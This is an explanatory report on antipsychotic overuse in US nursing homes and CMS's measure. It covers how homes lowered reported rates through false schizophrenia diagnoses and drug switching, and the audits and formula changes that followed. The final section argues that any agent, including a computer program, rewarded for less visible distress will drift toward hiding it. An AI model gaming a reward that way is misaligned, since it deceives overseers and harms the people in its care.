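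Maust's team used records of drugs that Medicare paid for, which homes have little opportunity to misreport, while Crystal's team used what homes reported about themselves. Once CMS began publishing those reports, homes had a reason to make their figures look better. Some underreporting would make the fall after 2012 look steeper than it was, but it would not explain why the homes' reports showed no decline in 2011, when Maust's team found one. Crystal's study has only about a year of data from before the campaign, too little to establish a trend.

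Both studies needed a comparison group of similar nursing homes that the campaign did not reach, but there wasn't one. People with dementia who live elsewhere are an imperfect substitute. McKnight's Senior Living describes a report by Elizabeth Carter on people with dementia in private Medicare plans who lived in the community, including in assisted living. Their antipsychotic use rose from 12.6% in 2012 to 13.4% in 2015, while use in nursing homes fell. The FDA's warnings applied to both groups, so they can't explain the difference. Something specific to nursing homes was reducing use, and the campaign is an obvious candidate, along with ordinary inspections and the publicity around the lawsuits against drug companies. This comparison is weak, however, because people in the community have milder dementia on average and different doctors.

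The star ratings seem to have had a small effect of their own. In *The Impact of Changing the CMS Nursing Home Compare 5-Star Ratings*, Fashaw, Shireman and colleagues (2020) followed about a million residents with dementia per quarter from 2013 to 2016. Antipsychotic use was already falling among white, Black and Hispanic residents before 2015, and it dropped further in the quarter when the ratings changed, by 0.48% among Black residents.

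On balance the campaign probably helped, but CMS goes too far when it credits the campaign with the whole reduction.

### Which state efforts worked

Crystal and colleagues concluded that states did best when they combined education with inspections, published comparisons between homes, and persuaded doctors and staff that using fewer drugs was good practice. Antipsychotic use fell by 57.2% in Texas between 2011 and 2019, the largest fall of any state. In North Carolina, where the coalition built on existing working relationships, use fell by 47.6%. Large states such as California and New York started slowly and improved more in later years.

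This is plausible, but the evidence comes mostly from interviews with people who ran the state programmes and had reason to think well of them. The researchers did not test statistically whether states that used a given method improved more than other states. Texas started in last place, so it had the most room to improve. Georgia is one of the study's examples of rapid success but is not on its list of the 15 states with the largest reductions by 2019.

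It is also unclear whether homes became better at choosing who should get the drugs. Crystal's team suggest that they did, because use fell by 29% among all residents but by only 21% among those who were physically aggressive. But in percentage points, use fell more among the aggressive residents, from 48.2% to 38.2%, than among residents overall, from 22.9% to 16.2%. After adjustment for other factors, physically aggressive residents had roughly twice the odds of being on an antipsychotic in both 2011 and 2016, so homes were choosing who got the drugs in much the same way.

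Homes with few registered nurses reduced their antipsychotic use almost as much as better-staffed homes. In 2016 the homes with the fewest registered nurses gave each resident an average of 17 minutes of a nurse's time a day, and those with the most gave 50. Antipsychotic use fell by 28% in the first group and by 31% in the second. The homes with the fewest nurses still ended with higher use, at 18.3% of residents compared with 14.5%.

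### How long residents stay on the drugs

The percentage of residents on a drug can fall because fewer people start it or because people stop sooner. Shireman, Roma and colleagues (2026) studied how soon people stopped in *Impact of national partnership to improve dementia care on antipsychotic use duration*. They followed 38,275 long-stay residents with dementia who began an antipsychotic between 2010 and 2017, and measured how many of the next 180 days each resident spent on the drug.

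The average was 125.9 days before the campaign, 120.5 days once it had begun, and 120.6 days after the change to the star ratings. After adjustment for other differences, residents who started the drug during the campaign were 17% more likely to stop at any given point within the six months than those who started earlier. But more than half of residents in every period were still taking the drug after six months.

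This is a poor result for the duty to try gradual dose reductions, which long predates the campaign. The American Psychiatric Association advises doctors to try tapering the drug within four months, but most of these residents were still on it well after that. Some of them may have relapsed when a doctor lowered the dose, but the withdrawal trials suggest that many others could have stopped safely.

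Much of the fall in use therefore probably came from fewer new prescriptions. The number of residents in the sample who started an antipsychotic fell from 6,241 in 2011 to 3,994 in 2017. These figures overstate the drop somewhat, because Shireman's team had to leave out people in private Medicare plans, whose numbers were growing. Avoiding a first prescription is better for a resident than stopping one later, since the added risk of pneumonia is highest in the first weeks. But a campaign that mainly prevents new prescriptions does little for residents who are already sedated.

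### Assisted living and the wider population

More than 900,000 of the 2.2 million people in American nursing homes and assisted living facilities have dementia, according to Michigan Public (2026). The federal rules cover only nursing homes. States regulate assisted living, and their rules and rates of antipsychotic use differ, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Antipsychotic use in assisted living communities varies greatly across U.S. states* (2023). Marjorie Tingley's facility was therefore not subject to a federal antipsychotic measure.

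Zimmerman, Sloane and colleagues surveyed 250 assisted living communities in seven states (*Antipsychotic and Psychotropic Prescribing in Assisted Living*, 2020). Antipsychotics were taken by 19% of all residents and 27% of those with dementia. In communities with no registered or licensed practical nurse, 34% of residents took one, twice the rate in the others. These figures may include people with schizophrenia, so they are not directly comparable with CMS's.

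*Psychotropic medication prescribing in assisted living and nursing home residents with dementia* (Coe, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined both settings after the campaign began. KFF Health News reports that researchers who followed prescribing through 2017 found that the campaign "did not appear to affect antipsychotic prescribing" in assisted living. But according to AMDA's *Do Nursing Home Prescribing Patterns Influence Antipsychotic Use in Assisted Living?*, one study found that the reductions in nursing homes seem to have spread to affiliated assisted living communities. Its researchers thought that company-wide standards might matter more than local doctors' habits. If so, facilities with no affiliated nursing home would have been the least likely to change.

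In a wider study published in JAMA in January 2026, *Prescribing Patterns of Potentially Inappropriate CNS-Active Medications in Older Adults*, Yang, Leng and colleagues linked a national survey to Medicare records for about 4,800 people from 2013 to 2021. They estimated that 25% of those with dementia were prescribed at least one potentially inappropriate drug that acts on the brain, compared with 17% of people with normal cognition. They counted only prescriptions that lasted at least 28 days, according to NIH's *People with dementia prescribed risky drugs* (2026).

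The 25% figure covers five classes of drug, not just antipsychotics, and comes from a survey of older people generally rather than nursing home residents. The most common of these drugs were benzodiazepines, a group of sedatives that includes diazepam (Valium). The figure shows how much risky prescribing lies outside the antipsychotic measure. Among all the Medicare patients in the study, use of benzodiazepines and sleeping pills fell, while antipsychotic use rose from 2.6% to 3.6%, according to UCLA Health's *One in four older Americans with dementia prescribed risky brain-altering drugs*. In 2021, more than two-thirds of patients on the five classes had no documented reason for them. Some may have had a good reason, because billing records often omit symptoms such as agitation.

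Even inside nursing homes, the campaign reduced only the use of antipsychotics. The share of long-stay residents prescribed any psychotropic drug stayed at about 80% from 2011 to 2019, according to HHS OIG, as growing use of anticonvulsants offset the fall in antipsychotics.

### England and Australia

Antipsychotic prescribing to people with dementia also fell in England after Banerjee's 2009 report. As in the United States, there was no comparison group, so the report's effect is hard to separate from that of the earlier warnings about strokes and deaths.

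Many care home residents were still on antipsychotics after the fall. *Psychotropic prescribing for English care home residents with dementia* covers 1,425 residents of 86 homes between 2014 and 2016. Of these, 246 (17%) were prescribed an antipsychotic. The homes in the WHELD trial had a similar rate, 18%. Crystal's figure for American residents with dementia in 2016 was 21%, which excludes people with schizophrenia. England's rate was somewhat lower, but the two countries were closer than their different approaches might suggest. Among the English residents, 58% were on a psychotropic drug of some kind.

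Australia relied more on the law. Its government introduced rules on chemical restraint in 2019, while a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with wide powers, was investigating the country's aged care. It tightened the rules in 2021, after the Commission reported. An Australian home can lawfully admit that it is restraining someone, so regulators and families can at least examine the restraint.

But the Australian rules, like the American ones, depend on honest diagnoses and on homes' honest classification of their own prescriptions. Antipsychotic use in the United States rose again while the 1987 Act remained in force, which suggests that such rules need steady enforcement.

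### CMS's reply to the Inspector General in 2026

HHS OIG's March 2026 review of 40 inspections ended with four recommendations. CMS accepted none of them outright.

The first recommendation was that CMS should give homes better resources on dementia care and give the public more information. HHS OIG had found broken links on the National Partnership's website and materials more than a decade old. It suggested that CMS might publish the percentage of each home's residents with dementia who receive an antipsychotic. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed. It asked HHS OIG to close the recommendation as already carried out, citing its new guidance for inspectors and the antipsychotic rates on its website. But those rates combine residents with and without dementia, so CMS had not addressed the suggestion to publish a rate for residents with dementia.

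CMS rejected the next two recommendations, which in draft called on it to strengthen the accountability of medical directors and pharmacists. It argued that its authority extends only to nursing homes. It can cite a home whose medical director neglects his duties, but it refers cases against the director himself to the Justice Department or HHS OIG. The legal point is reasonable, and HHS OIG reworded both recommendations to ask mainly for education and training, which CMS can offer without power over individual doctors. HHS OIG has asked CMS to reconsider.

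The last recommendation was to help homes improve their policies, for instance on what a pharmacist should do when a doctor ignores their advice. CMS again took no clear position and asked for the recommendation to be closed. It said it was not helping homes one by one because its inspection budget has been almost flat since 2015. Even with the increase it requested for 2026, it expected to complete only 65% of the inspections that the law requires across all types of care provider. This is a bigger problem than the out-of-date website, because the duties in the 1987 Act depend on inspectors to enforce them.

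CMS may also change its policy on antipsychotics in nursing homes, which it was reviewing in March 2026, according to a news digest, CAHF's *OIG Accuses Nursing Homes of “Masking” Antipsychotic Use* (2026). In an article that month, the Washington Post asked whether the government should loosen its restrictions. LeadingAge, an association of care providers, says many of the industry responses in the article came from Project PAUSE, a coalition that also wants the FDA to reconsider its boxed warning. The coalition has persuaded Congress to direct health officials to revise the antipsychotic measure so that it better separates appropriate from inappropriate prescribing. The present measure counts a terrified man helped by a low dose the same as a woman drugged for yelling at night. But to distinguish between them, CMS would have to rely on the diagnoses and symptoms that homes record.

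## How nursing homes gamed the antipsychotic measure

According to CMS, the share of long-stay residents on antipsychotics has fallen by about 40% since 2011. For most of that time, CMS calculated the figure from nursing homes' own reports about their residents, excluding residents with certain diagnoses. A home could therefore lower its rate by taking residents off the drugs or by changing what it reported about residents who stayed on them.

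### The formula and its exclusions

Until January 2026, CMS calculated the antipsychotic measure as the percentage of a home's long-stay residents who had received an antipsychotic in the week before an assessment. CMS excluded residents whom the home had reported as having schizophrenia, Huntington's disease or Tourette's syndrome.

Antipsychotics are standard treatment for schizophrenia, and doctors also use them to control the involuntary movements of Huntington's disease and the tics of Tourette's. Excluding these residents makes sense, because counting them would make a home that took them in look worse than one that turned them away. But CMS accepted the diagnosis the home reported, even if nothing else in the resident's records supported it.

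Suppose a home has 100 long-stay residents. Thirty take an antipsychotic, and five of those thirty have schizophrenia. The measure excludes residents with schizophrenia, so the home reports 25 of 95, or 26.3%. Staff then record a false schizophrenia diagnosis for 15 of the other 25 residents on the drugs. The home now reports 10 of 80, or 12.5%, which is less than half its earlier rate, although no resident's treatment has changed.

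| | Honest report | After 15 false diagnoses | After 13 residents stop the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents taking an antipsychotic | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Residents reported as having schizophrenia | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Residents the measure covers | 95 | 80 | 95 |
| Of those, taking an antipsychotic | 25 | 10 | 12 |
| Published rate | 26.3% | 12.5% | 12.6% |

The home might record 15 false diagnoses in an afternoon, but to reach about the same rate honestly, it would have to take 13 residents off the drugs. A doctor would have to lower each resident's dose, and staff would have to watch for relapses and find other ways to calm anyone who became upset.

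A false schizophrenia diagnosis helps the home only if the resident takes an antipsychotic. Falsely diagnosing a resident who doesn't take one would raise the rate slightly, to 25 of 94 (26.6%). But people with schizophrenia usually take antipsychotics too, so investigators need other clues to spot false diagnoses. One clue is age, because symptoms usually appear in teenagers and young adults and rarely begin late in life. Another is medical history, because someone who has had schizophrenia for fifty years should have seen doctors about it.

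Homes could also leave some antipsychotics out of the count without any dishonesty, because of the seven-day window. AHCA/NCAL's *Percent of Long-Stay Resident Who Received an Antipsychotic Medication* (2026), a guide from the nursing homes' main trade association, tells homes not to record, for example, a long-acting injection given three weeks before the assessment. Under the same rules, homes must record prochlorperazine, a nausea drug, because it is also an antipsychotic.

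### Diagnoses without a medical history

HHS OIG's *CMS Could Improve the Data It Uses To Monitor Antipsychotic Drugs* (May 2021) compared the homes' reports with Medicare claims, the bills that providers and pharmacies submit for payment. In 2018, 249,135 of about 1.08 million long-stay residents aged 65 or over had a claim for an antipsychotic. For 12,091 of these, or 5%, the home had not reported the drug in the same quarter. Some homes may have hidden it, but a resident who took haloperidol for a fortnight between two assessments would also have a claim and no report, so the figure doesn't distinguish concealment from use outside the short period each assessment covers.

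Nursing homes reported schizophrenia in 98,227 residents aged 65 or over. For 29,617 of them, or 30%, Medicare had no claim from 2017 or 2018 for a visit, procedure, test or supplies that mentioned schizophrenia. Of these 29,617 residents, 71% had a claim for an antipsychotic.

HHS OIG says these residents may really have had schizophrenia but received no care for it. That would also be a serious failure, since most of them were taking a powerful drug for an illness that no doctor had billed for treating in two years. Error probably explains some cases too, because 29% of these residents had no claim for an antipsychotic, and a false diagnosis gained a home nothing if the resident wasn't taking one.

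The comparison could also miss false diagnoses. If a doctor diagnoses schizophrenia in a resident who doesn't have it and then lists it on a claim, the claim appears to confirm the diagnosis. The 30% is an estimate of unsupported diagnoses, and the share that were false could be lower or higher.

Thomas, Gebeloff and Silver-Greenberg (2021) covered the subject four months later in the New York Times article *Phony diagnoses hide high rates of drugging at nursing homes*. They pointed to staff shortages and reporting failures as well as the diagnoses. According to the trade publication McKnight's, they found that schizophrenia diagnoses in nursing homes had risen by 70% since 2012. One in nine residents had the diagnosis, compared with one in 150 people in the general population. They also found that at least a fifth of residents were taking antipsychotics, well above the official rate.

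The 70% rise is better evidence than the comparison with the general population, which exaggerates the problem because people with a severe mental illness are more likely than others to end up in a nursing home. Homes may have admitted more people with schizophrenia over those years, but an illness that rarely begins in old age should not have become so much more common among old people in less than a decade. The Lown Institute's *Overdiagnosis of schizophrenia in nursing homes is rampant* also attributes part of the reported decline in antipsychotic use to the extra diagnoses, and its headline describes Black residents as especially affected.

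### The increase after 2015

HHS OIG's *Long-Term Trends of Psychotropic Drug Use in Nursing Homes* (2022) found that in 2015, homes reported schizophrenia in 6,465 residents who had no matching claim in that year or the one before. By 2019 that number had risen 194% to 19,009, while the total number of residents reported as having schizophrenia rose 35%. More than three-quarters of the 19,009 had a claim for an antipsychotic. The earlier report gave a higher number for 2019, 29,617, probably because the two reports counted different groups of residents.

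CMS added the antipsychotic measure to the star ratings in 2015, so the timing fits the theory that homes were protecting their ratings. The timing doesn't prove it, because the comparison begins in 2015 and can't show how fast unsupported diagnoses were growing before then.

Unsupported schizophrenia diagnoses were concentrated in a small number of homes. In 99 homes, at least a fifth of the residents had one, and 88% of those homes were for-profit. One home with the top five-star rating reported schizophrenia in 36 residents. Medicare claims supported the diagnosis in three of them, and 29 of the 36 had antipsychotic prescriptions that the measure excluded. Honest mistakes would probably be spread more evenly across homes.

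### What staff said about the diagnoses

Claims data can show that a schizophrenia diagnosis has no supporting medical history, but not why a nursing home recorded it. The best source on the reasons is HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia* (2026), which quotes what staff told inspectors. It draws on the same 40 inspections as the companion report on the misuse of the drugs, so it also can't show how common inappropriate diagnosis was.

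One director of nursing called adding schizophrenia diagnoses a bad practice but said everyone knew "schizophrenia will fix the Quality Measures." A nurse at another home said staff routinely added the diagnosis "to help our quality measures." At a third home, the reported antipsychotic rate fell from more than 80% to 5% within a few years as staff systematically added schizophrenia to residents' records.

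Lowering a rate that much through diagnoses alone takes a lot of them. A home with 100 residents, 80 of them on an antipsychotic and none with an excluded diagnosis, would have to record schizophrenia for 79 of the 80 to reach 5% without taking anyone off the drugs. The measure would then count only 21 residents, one of them on an antipsychotic. The real home may have had some residents with genuine schizophrenia, and may have stopped the drugs in a few others. It was also not typical, since its starting rate was several times the national average. But anyone who looked up its new rate would have thought it was one of the most careful homes in the country.

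Some homes routinely added schizophrenia diagnoses to residents' records. Their electronic records alerted nurses to any resident on an antipsychotic without the diagnosis. Elsewhere, staff gave clinicians printed lists of such residents. One nurse practitioner added the diagnosis to dozens of records in a single day after someone phoned to tell him the drugs were "triggering something."

Staff at several homes also added schizophrenia diagnoses to assessments they had already submitted. CMS lets homes correct errors in past assessments, and the staff told CMS that they were fixing data-entry or transcription mistakes. Inspectors concluded that the homes were replacing accurate assessments with inaccurate ones. In one week, nurses at one home submitted these changes for at least five residents, though there was no evidence that a clinician had diagnosed any of them with schizophrenia.

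Staff at some homes said the instructions came from the company that owned the home. They described seminars on how to add a schizophrenia diagnosis and change earlier assessments. At two homes, company officials told staff to record schizophrenia for any resident on an antipsychotic who had a condition under a "schizophrenia umbrella". The umbrella covered more than 200 conditions, including alcoholism, epilepsy, coma and attention deficit disorder. Some staff objected. At one home, staff said the director of nursing, acting for the company, refused to sign assessments until they added the diagnosis.

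Some doctors had a reason to misdiagnose residents apart from the star rating, because a schizophrenia diagnosis could also satisfy inspectors and the pharmacist who reviewed a resident's medicines each month. One medical director diagnosed a 77-year-old without seeing or evaluating the resident, and acknowledged that he did so because he had prescribed antipsychotics. Another used schizoaffective disorder, a related illness that combines psychosis with episodes of depression or mania, because he said no one would then question the drug. A third called it "a wastebasket diagnosis" that satisfied the pharmacy.

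### What a false diagnosis does to a resident

Nobody's treatment changes in the worked example, but a false diagnosis can still harm a resident. Once staff attribute a woman's shouting to schizophrenia, they have less reason to look for a painful hip or an infection. HHS OIG describes an 85-year-old with a schizophrenia diagnosis whose nursing home had not done the laboratory tests needed to rule out an acute illness. A psychiatric physician assistant concluded that a sudden change in the resident's health was the more likely cause of the symptoms. Other residents missed dementia care, including non-drug approaches, because staff treated them as though they had schizophrenia.

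The schizophrenia diagnosis also stays in the record. A hospital doctor who reads it years later may continue the antipsychotic, believing that stopping it would cause a psychotic relapse. At one home, the attending physician kept adding schizophrenia to a resident's chart while the resident's psychiatrist kept noting that the resident did not have it.

Relatives could have challenged many of these diagnoses if they had known about them. One relative had gone with a resident to all of his appointments at the veterans' health service, and nobody there or at the home had mentioned schizoaffective disorder. A court-appointed guardian learned of a 78-year-old woman's diagnosis a month before the guardian was due to report to the court on her condition. Neither could have given informed consent to a drug without knowing what the home claimed to be treating.

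### Switching to other sedating drugs

A home can also lower its rate by switching residents to a different sedative. The measure counts only antipsychotics, so a resident who moves from quetiapine to an anticonvulsant such as Depakote, which Abbott had marketed to nursing homes for this purpose, leaves the numerator but stays in the denominator. If the home in the example switched 15 residents, it would report 10 of 95, or 10.5%. That is lower than the 12.5% it gets from 15 false diagnoses, and it doesn't require falsifying anything.

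CMS tells inspectors in its guidance that a home reducing antipsychotics should not increase its use of other psychotropic drugs unless residents have a clinical need for them. But HHS OIG found that the share of long-stay residents prescribed an anticonvulsant rose from 28% in 2011 to 40% in 2019, while the share prescribed an antipsychotic fell from 31% to 22%.

This evidence is suggestive, but weaker than the evidence on false diagnoses. HHS OIG did not review medical records, so it could not tell why doctors prescribed the anticonvulsants, which treat epilepsy and some kinds of nerve pain. Over the same years, American doctors were prescribing one of them, gabapentin, much more widely for pain, partly to avoid opioids, so some of the increase would have happened without any campaign against antipsychotics. Anticonvulsant use also rose by 12 percentage points while antipsychotic use fell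 by 9, so at least a quarter of the rise can't be one-for-one replacement.

The share of residents on some psychotropic drug stayed at about 80% throughout, but this doesn't prove that homes merely swapped one drug for another. HHS OIG's definition of psychotropic drugs includes antidepressants, so a woman who takes both an antidepressant and risperidone, and then stops the risperidone, is still counted in the 80% even if she received no substitute.

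A better test would follow individual residents. If doctors were substituting, residents who stopped an antipsychotic would be much more likely than similar residents to start an anticonvulsant in the next few weeks, with no record of seizures or pain. Until a large study shows this, it is reasonable to believe that substitution happened, because homes had a motive and the drugs were easy to obtain, but not to estimate how often.

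Switching from an antipsychotic to an anticonvulsant may be no better for the resident. Anticonvulsants can also sedate, and several carry their own boxed warnings, for risks including liver failure and vision loss.

### Audits

CMS noticed in 2016 that homes were misreporting schizophrenia to improve their scores. It tried special inspections, and in 2022 it piloted a cheaper method, auditing records without visiting the home. In its reply to HHS OIG, CMS said it found residents in the pilot whose records did not adequately document psychiatric symptoms and whose behaviour came from dementia.

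Routine schizophrenia audits began in early 2023. A home that fails one can lose stars, according to CMS's *Updates to the Nursing Home Care Compare Website* (2023). LeadingAge's *CMS Shares Additional Information on Schizophrenia Audits* explains that CMS looks for suspicious patterns in the assessments and notifies the homes it selects by certified letter.

The penalty is well aimed because it takes away what the home was trying to gain. How well it deters homes depends on how likely an audit is and how many homes fail, and outsiders can't easily judge either because CMS doesn't publish the findings. HHS OIG has urged CMS to post them beside each home's inspection reports. It also wants CMS to consider larger fines and to look for patterns across homes with the same owner, which would make sense if the instructions came from company headquarters.

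CMS neither accepted nor rejected these recommendations, and pointed to its existing audits and fines for falsified assessments. HHS OIG still lists all three of its recommendations as open and expects an update in May 2027.

### The new calculation

In January 2026 CMS also changed the formula. The measure now counts a long-stay resident as receiving an antipsychotic if any of these is true:

- The home's assessment shows that the resident received one in the previous seven days.
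- A pharmacy filled a prescription for one during the quarter, according to Medicare or Medicaid claims.
- A physician administered one during the quarter, according to claims.

The additional sources include drugs that a home fails to report and drugs taken outside the seven-day window, so a monthly injection is much less likely to go uncounted.

The measure now excludes a resident with schizophrenia, Tourette's or Huntington's only if the diagnosis appears in both the home's assessment and claims. In the example, if the 15 false diagnoses appear only in the home's assessments, all 15 residents are counted again and the home's reported rate returns to 26.3%.

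CMS needs continuous coverage to check a resident's claims, so the formula also excludes people with certain gaps or changes in their insurance. According to AHCA/NCAL, it excludes a resident who switches from traditional Medicare to a private Medicare plan during the quarter, but she can be counted again the next quarter if she stays in the new plan.

CMS's *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025) estimated that the new method would raise the national figure from 14.64% to 16.98%. The increase would come from counting residents already taking antipsychotics whom the old method had missed.

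CMS planned to set the star-rating thresholds by dividing homes into ten equal groups according to their rates. If every home's rate had risen by the same amount, no home's position would have changed. Homes with the most hidden antipsychotic use lose position to homes that reported honestly.

Under the new method, a false diagnosis can still exclude a resident from the measure if it also appears in a claim. The claims CMS checks include the nursing home's own, and AHCA/NCAL advises homes to make sure that diagnoses such as schizophrenia appear on them. That advice is reasonable for residents who have the illness, but a dishonest home could also add a false diagnosis to its claims, although lying on a bill to the government is riskier than ticking a box on an assessment. A false diagnosis by an outside doctor would also pass. HHS OIG calls the revision an important step but wants CMS to check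 whether it removes the incentive to misdiagnose.

### Hospice residents

The new formula also leaves out residents in hospice care. There is a case that homes shouldn't lose stars for giving these residents antipsychotics. Doctors use small doses of haloperidol and related drugs for nausea and confusion at the end of life, when a higher risk of death some months later hardly matters.

Consumer Voice (2026) and five other advocacy groups objected to the hospice exclusion in an April letter to the head of CMS. They argue that it gives homes a reason to enrol residents in hospice when they aren't dying, when hospice fraud is already a public concern. They also point out that many hospice patients are in pain or confused and can't say so, and that staff may sedate them because their behaviour doesn't fit the idea of a peaceful death. The measure was meant to address the same problem in residents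 with dementia.

Hospice enrolment is harder to fake in bulk than a diagnosis, because a doctor has to certify that the resident is dying and a hospice has to take on the care. The gain would also be modest. If the home in the example moved five residents on antipsychotics into hospice, its rate would fall from 26.3% to 22.2% (20 of 90). But the advocates are right that the measure won't show how heavily homes sedate dying residents. CMS could address both concerns by publishing a separate rate for residents in hospice.

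CMS also misapplied the hospice exclusion for the first quarter of 2026. Its hospice data were incomplete, so it wrongly counted some hospice residents, about 2% of everyone in the measure, according to AHCA/NCAL's *Hospice Exclusion Correction Announced for the Long-Stay Antipsychotic Measure*. CMS expects little effect on the ratings and plans to publish corrected figures on 28 October 2026. In March, it had already corrected its *Minimum Data Set (MDS) 3.0 Quality Measures User's Manual* (2026) because the published lists of drug codes were out of date, although its own calculations had used the right ones.

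The next edition of the manual takes effect on 1 January 2027. Skilled Nursing News reports that it updates the code lists and adds diagrams showing which residents are counted, but keeps the antipsychotic formula, including the hospice exclusion. The edition also retires the physical restraint measure. Homes had reduced restraints so far that their rates barely differed, and CMS had stopped using the measure in the star ratings in 2019.

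### How much of the fall was real

Drug claims are the best measure of how much antipsychotic use fell, because they don't depend on what a home wrote in its assessments or on anybody's diagnosis. By that count, use fell 9 percentage points between 2011 and 2019, from 31% to 22%, a relative decline of 29%. CMS's measure fell 9.6 points over about the same period, from 23.9% to 14.3%, a relative decline of 40%.

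The claims figure is higher than the other count because it includes anyone who filled a prescription at any time in the year. It also includes people who really have schizophrenia, most of whom presumably stayed on their drugs. If they made up 5 points of both the 31% and the 22%, use among everyone else fell from 26 points to 17, or by 35%. So the true fall was probably between 29% and 40%.

CMS's recalculation supports the same conclusion. It added about 2.3 percentage points to the national rate, roughly a quarter of the reported fall since 2011. Part of that increase comes from the longer window, which would also have raised the 2011 figure, so false diagnoses and unreported drugs account for less than 2.3 points. But the new method still misses false diagnoses that also appear on a claim. Given both caveats, about three-quarters of the reported fall in antipsychotic use was probably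 real, and perhaps more.

That is a better result than the stories from individual homes would suggest, because the worst misreporting seems to have been concentrated in relatively few places. A national average can stay roughly accurate even if a hundred or so homes report dishonestly. But a daughter choosing a home for her mother could look up a figure of 5% for a place where most residents take the drugs.

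Consumer Voice argues that it is unclear how much inappropriate use fell, even where overall antipsychotic use did fall. Drug claims can't show this unless they include a diagnosis, which CMS again refused to require in 2022. Some residents who came off antipsychotics may also have started another sedative, and the measure doesn't record whether residents were less distressed.

### The dispute over the measure's future

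Advocates for residents and their opponents agree that the measure has faults, but the advocates want CMS to keep it and close the loopholes. In their April letter, Consumer Voice and its allies call it a critical tool and urge CMS to resist pressure from parts of the drug industry to abolish it. They overstate their case by claiming that misuse has worsened since the pandemic, which the official figures don't show, and that HHS OIG found the measure successful in reducing use. In its 2022 report, HHS OIG said more cautiously that CMS's monitoring had "likely contributed" to the decline.

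The Long Term Care Community Coalition (LTCCC, 2026), a signatory of the letter, also wants the public to see more of the data. Beside each home's official rate, it publishes an unadjusted rate that covers all residents, so that a false diagnosis can't remove anyone from the count. But CMS withholds any count between 1 and 10 to protect privacy. If 10 of a home's 50 long-stay residents take an antipsychotic, the public may see no unadjusted figure for them.

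Pharmacists, some care providers and Project PAUSE, a coalition that includes LeadingAge, criticize the measure, according to LAO's *CMS Reportedly Re-examining Antipsychotics Position* (2026). Their main complaint is that it treats every prescription outside three diagnoses as equally bad. Manatt objects that the measure doesn't account for the psychiatrists' guideline or the FDA's approval of brexpiprazole, so a home that follows both exactly still gets a worse score. The withdrawal trials give some support to Manatt's claim that pressure from the measure deprives some residents of drugs they need.

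Manatt's options include adding exclusions, using an evidence-based benchmark, removing the measure from the star ratings and retiring it. The American Society of Consultant Pharmacists (ASCP, 2026) supports a version that would consider whether the care team has documented why a resident needs the drug, whether it works and whether it is safe. ASCP also correctly points out that the inspections in HHS OIG's 2026 reports are old and come from a small group of troubled homes. The inspections predate both the routine audits and the new formula.

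The critics are right that the correct rate isn't zero, but their remedies are less convincing. If CMS excluded residents who take brexpiprazole for agitation in Alzheimer's disease, a home could remove many residents from its count with a diagnosis far easier to record than schizophrenia, because many of the residents the measure is meant to protect already have Alzheimer's and some agitation. ASCP's proposal would depend on notes by the staff whose prescribing is in question. Homes that wrote "schizophrenia" to satisfy a pharmacist could learn to write whatever improved their results under the new measure.

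ASCP blames the measure for the false diagnoses, but retiring the measure would not end them. Medical directors also used the diagnoses to get past pharmacists and inspectors, whose checks would continue. Retiring the measure would also deprive the public of the main figure it has for comparing homes.

Counting residents regardless of diagnosis would remove the incentive to invent one. It would also penalise homes that care for people with schizophrenia, who already have trouble finding a place. CMS could avoid much of that penalty by publishing the complete rate beside the adjusted one, as LTCCC does, and basing star ratings only on the adjusted rate. Families and inspectors could then question homes where the two rates differ widely.

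Someone would still have to read the charts and talk to the residents to find out which prescriptions were justified. State inspectors do that work on a budget that has hardly grown since 2015, although CMS says complaint investigations have risen by more than 20%.

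## What the episode is a precedent for

The history of antipsychotics in nursing homes fits an argument about any agent whose job is to respond to suffering. The agent is whoever or whatever chooses the response, such as a nurse, a company or a computer program.

1. Somebody rewards an agent when visible distress falls.
2. Visible distress falls if the agent relieves the distress, but also if the agent only hides it.
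3. Hiding distress is cheaper than relieving it.
4. Whoever gives the reward cannot tell the two apart.
5. The agent will therefore tend to hide distress.

The agent can come to hide distress just by drifting towards whatever is easy and earns the reward. It need not be cruel, or even aware that it is hiding anything.

### Testing the argument on nursing homes

Quiet residents meant an easier shift and fewer complaints for nurses, though no bonus, and many homes certainly wanted quiet. Human Rights Watch's *They Want Docile* (2018) draws on visits to 109 homes in six states and interviews with 323 people. Most of the homes had above-average antipsychotic use, so the accounts can't establish how common a practice was. A Texas social worker listed residents' repeated cries of "help me" among the behaviours that most often led to an antipsychotic. But the rewards didn't all favour quiet. From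 2015 a home could lose stars in its rating for giving these drugs, and most staff presumably also wanted residents to feel better.

Besides relieving distress or hiding it, a home can remove it from a ward by getting rid of the person. Staff told Human Rights Watch that they screened out applicants with difficult behaviour, and a retired ombudsman (an official who takes up residents' complaints) said some homes would accept a penalty for an unlawful discharge "just to get rid of them." Marjorie Tingley's facility refused to take her back. The argument should therefore include moving distress elsewhere, which can cost a home even less.

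The incentive studies support the claim that hiding distress is cheaper, but some homes' experience contradicts it. A nursing director in Kansas said her home had halved its antipsychotic use in six months without adding nurse aides, although it did hire more activities staff. A nurse at another Kansas home, where 55% of residents had once taken the drugs, said residents needed less staff time without them. Many had previously been so drugged that they needed wheelchairs.

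These accounts come from staff describing their own success. Staff at the second home said that only residents with an approved diagnosis still took the drugs, but they would say the same if the home had invented diagnoses. Still, a resident who can walk to the toilet takes less work than one who can't, so hiding distress may save work only on the first evening. The argument holds if the nurse who asks for the drug is thinking about that evening. In the Kansas director's home, even the doctor expected chaos without the drugs.

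Caregivers may be able to tell whether sedation has relieved distress or only hidden it. In *How Do Persons with Dementia Suffer*, Karlawish argues that they can recognise suffering even in someone who says she is fine, because their work involves perceiving and supporting her mind. If he is right, the people best placed to see distress are those who spend the most time with the resident, and these are mostly not the owners, regulators or doctors on the phone.

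Even close relatives can mistake a drug's effects for old age. A California woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Laura F. thought her 90-year-old mother was declining from age. Her mother had been on risperidone for more than two years, and when the home stopped it, she began to talk and read again, according to Laura. One family's account can't prove that the drug caused the decline, but it shows why nobody had questioned it. Laura could have found out much earlier if somebody had tried a lower dose. The people giving the reward usually don't distinguish relief from hidden distress, because checking takes effort and they have little reason to do it.

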